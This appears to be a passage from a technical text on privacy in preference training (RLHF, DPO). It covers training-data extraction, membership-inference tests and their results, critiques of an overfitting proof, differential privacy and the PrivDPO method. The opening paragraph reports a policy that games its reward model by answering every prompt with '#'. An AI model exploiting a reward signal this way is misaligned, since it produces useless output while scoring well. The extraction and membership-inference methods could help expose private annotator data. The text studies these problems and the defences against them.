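A memorization test can miss a large effect of the training examples, as happened in one of the RLHF runs. When Pappu and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient to 0.005, the policy answered every prompt with "#", the character that begins a Python comment. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores, because comments made up 40% to 50% of the lines in the programs and every code-line target was marked good. Together the examples had ruined the policy, but a memorization test would not detect this because "#" alone matches none of the targets.

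The protection also depends on keeping the examples out of SFT. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the programs and then ran reinforcement learning with other data. Afterwards, the model retained between 43% and 47% of the 319 code lines it had memorized during fine-tuning. The researchers write in their summary that most memorized examples stay memorized, which slightly overstates the result for these lines. The KL coefficient mattered more for the file paths. The model repeated them in 54.8% of completions before reinforcement learning, and afterwards in 54.8% at a coefficient of 0.5, 46.8% at 0.1 and 12.6% at 0.005. A developer who uses the chosen responses for SFT before fitting a reward model to the same pairs therefore loses much of the protection.

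Edit distance can also miss text that a person would call copied, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). They gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, only the markers that open a user's turn, and it wrote questions resembling its training data. One multiple-choice question and its solution nearly matched a training example, but the wrong options differed. The two texts were 70% similar by edit distance, while a model that compares meanings scored them at 0.99 out of 1. The researchers estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted.

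This does not justify multiplying the 0.9% for RLHF by ten, because a looser matching criterion would also raise the figure for direct fine-tuning, and Barbero and colleagues had no control model. They found that examples were more likely to reappear when the earlier training data contained similar text, so the example itself may have contributed little to some matches.

Barbero and colleagues also extracted training questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on questions with known answers. The model reproduced at least one question word for word, and the probability of some questions rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during training. They find this surprising because PPO does not train the policy to write its prompts, and they do not identify the mechanism. Pappu and colleagues found a much smaller effect, with under 0.5% of reinforcement learning prompts memorized after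 70 passes over the data. In RLHF, a comparison's prompt may be easier to extract than its responses if developers reuse the prompt in the reinforcement learning stage.

### Recognizing a pair

Membership inference is easier than extraction because the tester already has the text and only has to decide whether the model trained on it. A test scores each candidate, and the usual summary is AUROC, the AUC measure used above for detecting swapped labels. Here it is the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5.

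Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a test for whole preference pairs. It compares the trained policy with the reference model:

$$\Delta\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

A high value suggests that the pair was in the training data. The test used two datasets. In the first, made of Stack Exchange questions and answers, the preferred answer is the one with more votes. In the second, made of film reviews, the preferred text is the more positive one. The table gives the AUROC for whole pairs.

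| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | Film reviews, DPO | Film reviews, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

For Mistral on Stack Exchange, SFT scored 0.55, close to PPO. After SFT on the chosen answers, the rejected answers were also slightly recognizable, at 0.61, although the model was never trained on them. This could be a side effect of learning the chosen answer to the same question, or it could come from a small difference between the training and test texts.

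On the film reviews, it was nearly impossible to tell which pairs the larger models had trained on with DPO. Feng and colleagues point out that the task is easy. After a fifth of one pass through the training data, Mistral ranked over 90% of pairs correctly, both in that data and outside it. Once a model has learned to prefer positive reviews, it gives a pair a large margin whether or not it trained on that pair, and DPO gives each remaining training pair little weight. Votes on Stack Exchange follow no such simple rule, so the model can lower its loss further by learning about individual pairs.

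### Why the test suits DPO

If $h$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference, the score is $e^{h(y_w)}-e^{h(y_l)}$ and the DPO margin is $\beta\,(h(y_w)-h(y_l))$. The two always have the same sign, and DPO trains the policy to raise the margin of every training pair. The test therefore measures almost the same quantity that DPO is designed to increase. In RLHF, the corresponding quantity is the reward model's margin, which Feng and colleagues did not test. Someone with access to the reward model might be able to identify its training pairs well, even if they could not identify any from the policy.

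The difference between DPO and PPO is much smaller in tests that don't use this ratio. Feng and colleagues also ran six general-purpose tests, most of which check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a text. For the chosen answers under Mistral, these tests averaged 0.57 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO, so DPO was only slightly easier to test. The ratio test scored 0.80 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO.

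The training settings may explain some of the gap. DPO ran for three passes at a learning rate about nine times PPO's and six times SFT's. Feng and colleagues list settings for SFT, PPO and DPO but none for the reward model, so it is unclear whether the reward model was trained on the tested pairs. If it was not, the PPO policy had no exposure to those pairs' labels, and one would expect a result near 0.5.

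### The overfitting argument

Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO should reveal more about its training examples than PPO. They drop the KL penalty and bound how far each policy's reward can fall short of the best possible. Because the bound is smaller for DPO on the training data but smaller for PPO on new data, they infer that DPO overfits. An overfitted model has an unusually low loss on its training examples, which makes them easier to recognize.

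The first step compares only upper limits on the shortfall, and a method with a smaller upper limit does not necessarily have a smaller shortfall. The analysis also uses the same bound on reward errors for both methods, although a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward may make errors of different sizes. Dropping the KL penalty means setting β to zero, which makes the DPO margin zero and the loss identical for every policy.

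For the second step, they prove a lower bound on the log-odds $s$ that an example was in the training data:

$$s\ \ge\ \log\Big(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n\alpha}\Big)^{n}\Big)-\frac{\ell}{T}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, a smaller α means stronger overfitting, $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $T$ reflects the randomness of training. The proof assumes that the losses on different examples are independent. Even if they are, the first term cannot exceed zero because it is the logarithm of a probability, and the second term only lowers the total. The bound therefore never guarantees better than even odds, which random guessing already achieves.

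In the two-response voting example, fully optimized DPO and RLHF end at the same policy, so no test could identify preference examples better on one than on the other. Any real difference must come from how training departs from full optimization, for instance because DPO updates the policy on each pair's exact words.

### Later tests on small and full-sized runs

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, repeated part of the pair test with a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained it with DPO for 100 steps on examples drawn at random from 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs, then compared the drawn pairs with the rest. The score was the difference between the two log-ratios, averaged over tokens. Its AUROC was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.06 over three runs.

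The learning rate was a hundredth of Feng and colleagues', so detection does not require a very high rate. Each run's test set had only 83 to 100 training pairs, which suggests that most of these pairs took part in a single step. One DPO step can apparently leave a recognizable trace, at least right after a short run. The test is sensitive because every pair starts with a margin of zero, so any later difference comes from training. There was no PPO or SFT run for comparison.

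Yang, Liu and Li also added artificial pairs in which the chosen response withholds an invented identifier and the rejected one discloses it. These pairs were nearly impossible to recognize, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54. They all demonstrate the same behavior in similar words, so training on some of them probably moved the margins of the others about as much as their own. Adding them lowered the overall AUROC to about 0.6, but even at the highest dose the HH-RLHF pairs were as recognizable as before, with an AUROC of 0.81.

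The strongest evidence against the view that DPO generally reveals its preference examples comes from a full-sized training pipeline. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the published training data of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched texts inside and outside the training data for length and vocabulary, and discarded outside texts that overlapped substantially with the training data. Their tests averaged 0.50 on the DPO data, which is chance, and 0.57 and 0.60 on the two sets of SFT data.

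This reverses the order that Feng and colleagues found, but the tests were different. Shi, Xiang and colleagues used general-purpose tests, many of which detect text that is unusually likely under the model. Such tests can miss the effect of DPO, which can widen a pair's margin while making both responses less likely. Repetition also made the SFT examples easier to detect, since they appeared about twice in the training data, compared with 1.1 times for the DPO examples. Because OLMo 2's SFT checkpoint is public, researchers could run the ratio test on the model's DPO pairs to check whether they left a trace that the general-purpose tests missed.

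### A guaranteed cap on one example's influence

Failed tests can't rule out a better test, whereas differential privacy provides a guarantee that holds against any of them. It requires training to be random, so that a dataset leads to a range of possible models with certain probabilities. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. Training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $O$ of possible results,

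$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome, such as a model that insults professors, by at most about 10.5% of its original value.

The cap also limits membership inference. If the training pairs are selected at random and δ is zero, no test can have an expected AUROC above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 0.52 at ε = 0.1, 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 3. A true AUROC of 0.93, like the one measured for DPO on Stack Exchange, is therefore impossible under any guarantee with ε below about 2.6.

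DP-SGD is the standard algorithm for getting such a guarantee. At each step, it scales down any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining influence of any one example. Ordinary DPO limits the weight on a pair to β, but it doesn't limit the length of $g$ or add noise, so it offers no such guarantee.

#### Protecting only the label

Often the two responses are public or written by a model, and only the annotator's choice is private. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give a method for this case called PrivDPO. It relies on the fact that a label flip shifts the DPO gradient by exactly $\beta g$. Noise in other directions would protect nothing, so PrivDPO randomizes only the weight. Instead of $\sigma(-m)$, it uses

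$$\sigma(-m)+\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\quad\text{or}\quad \sigma(-m)-1-\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

choosing the first with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. The average is still $\sigma(-m)$. If the label had been the other way round, the same two updates would have been possible with their probabilities exchanged. Someone who sees the update can therefore learn only a limited amount about the label.

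For a pair at a margin of zero and ε = 1, the weight is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. PrivDPO in effect adds label errors on purpose and corrects for them on average. Its updates are identical to those of rDPO, the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues built for random label errors, when the labels have been flipped at a rate of $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and rDPO uses that rate in its correction. Jiang and colleagues contrast their method with flipping labels at random in ordinary DPO, which does not correct for the bias this causes.

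We can therefore use Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds to estimate how many more pairs are needed to provide privacy. Under those bounds, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many pairs when a share $q$ of the labels is wrong. The table assumes an observer who starts with no idea which response won.

| ε | Labels flipped | Best chance of guessing a label | Pairs needed, relative to no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
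| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 1.2 times |

PrivDPO's guarantee covers one pass over the data, and each further pass with fresh randomness adds another ε. Flipping the labels once before training would avoid this, because later passes would reveal nothing new about the original labels. Under either method the guarantee applies to a single label, so the cap on the combined influence of 50 labels from one annotator is 50ε.

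#### The cost for RLHF and DPO

In the linear setting used for the proofs about redirecting a policy, label privacy should increase the amount of data RLHF and DPO need by the same factor, provided that the reward model and the policy use the same features. This is because a developer can flip the labels at the same rate and apply the same correction for both.

The methods differ more when the texts are private as well. The limits and noise of DP-SGD apply to the policy itself in DPO, but only to the reward model in RLHF, where the policy can then train on the reward model's scores without further noise. Anything computed from a private result stays private as long as later steps do not reuse the original data. Reusing the private prompts in reinforcement learning, or the chosen responses in SFT, would break that condition.

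RLHF does not necessarily lose less performance to the added noise. Noise makes the reward model less accurate, and the optimal policy divides every reward error by β. In the linear setting, the two methods are equivalent again once the noise and gradient limits are converted to DPO's units. In deep networks, either method could lose more. A reward model can be much smaller than the policy, which usually reduces the total noise, but reinforcement learning may push the policy toward responses whose scores the noise has raised.
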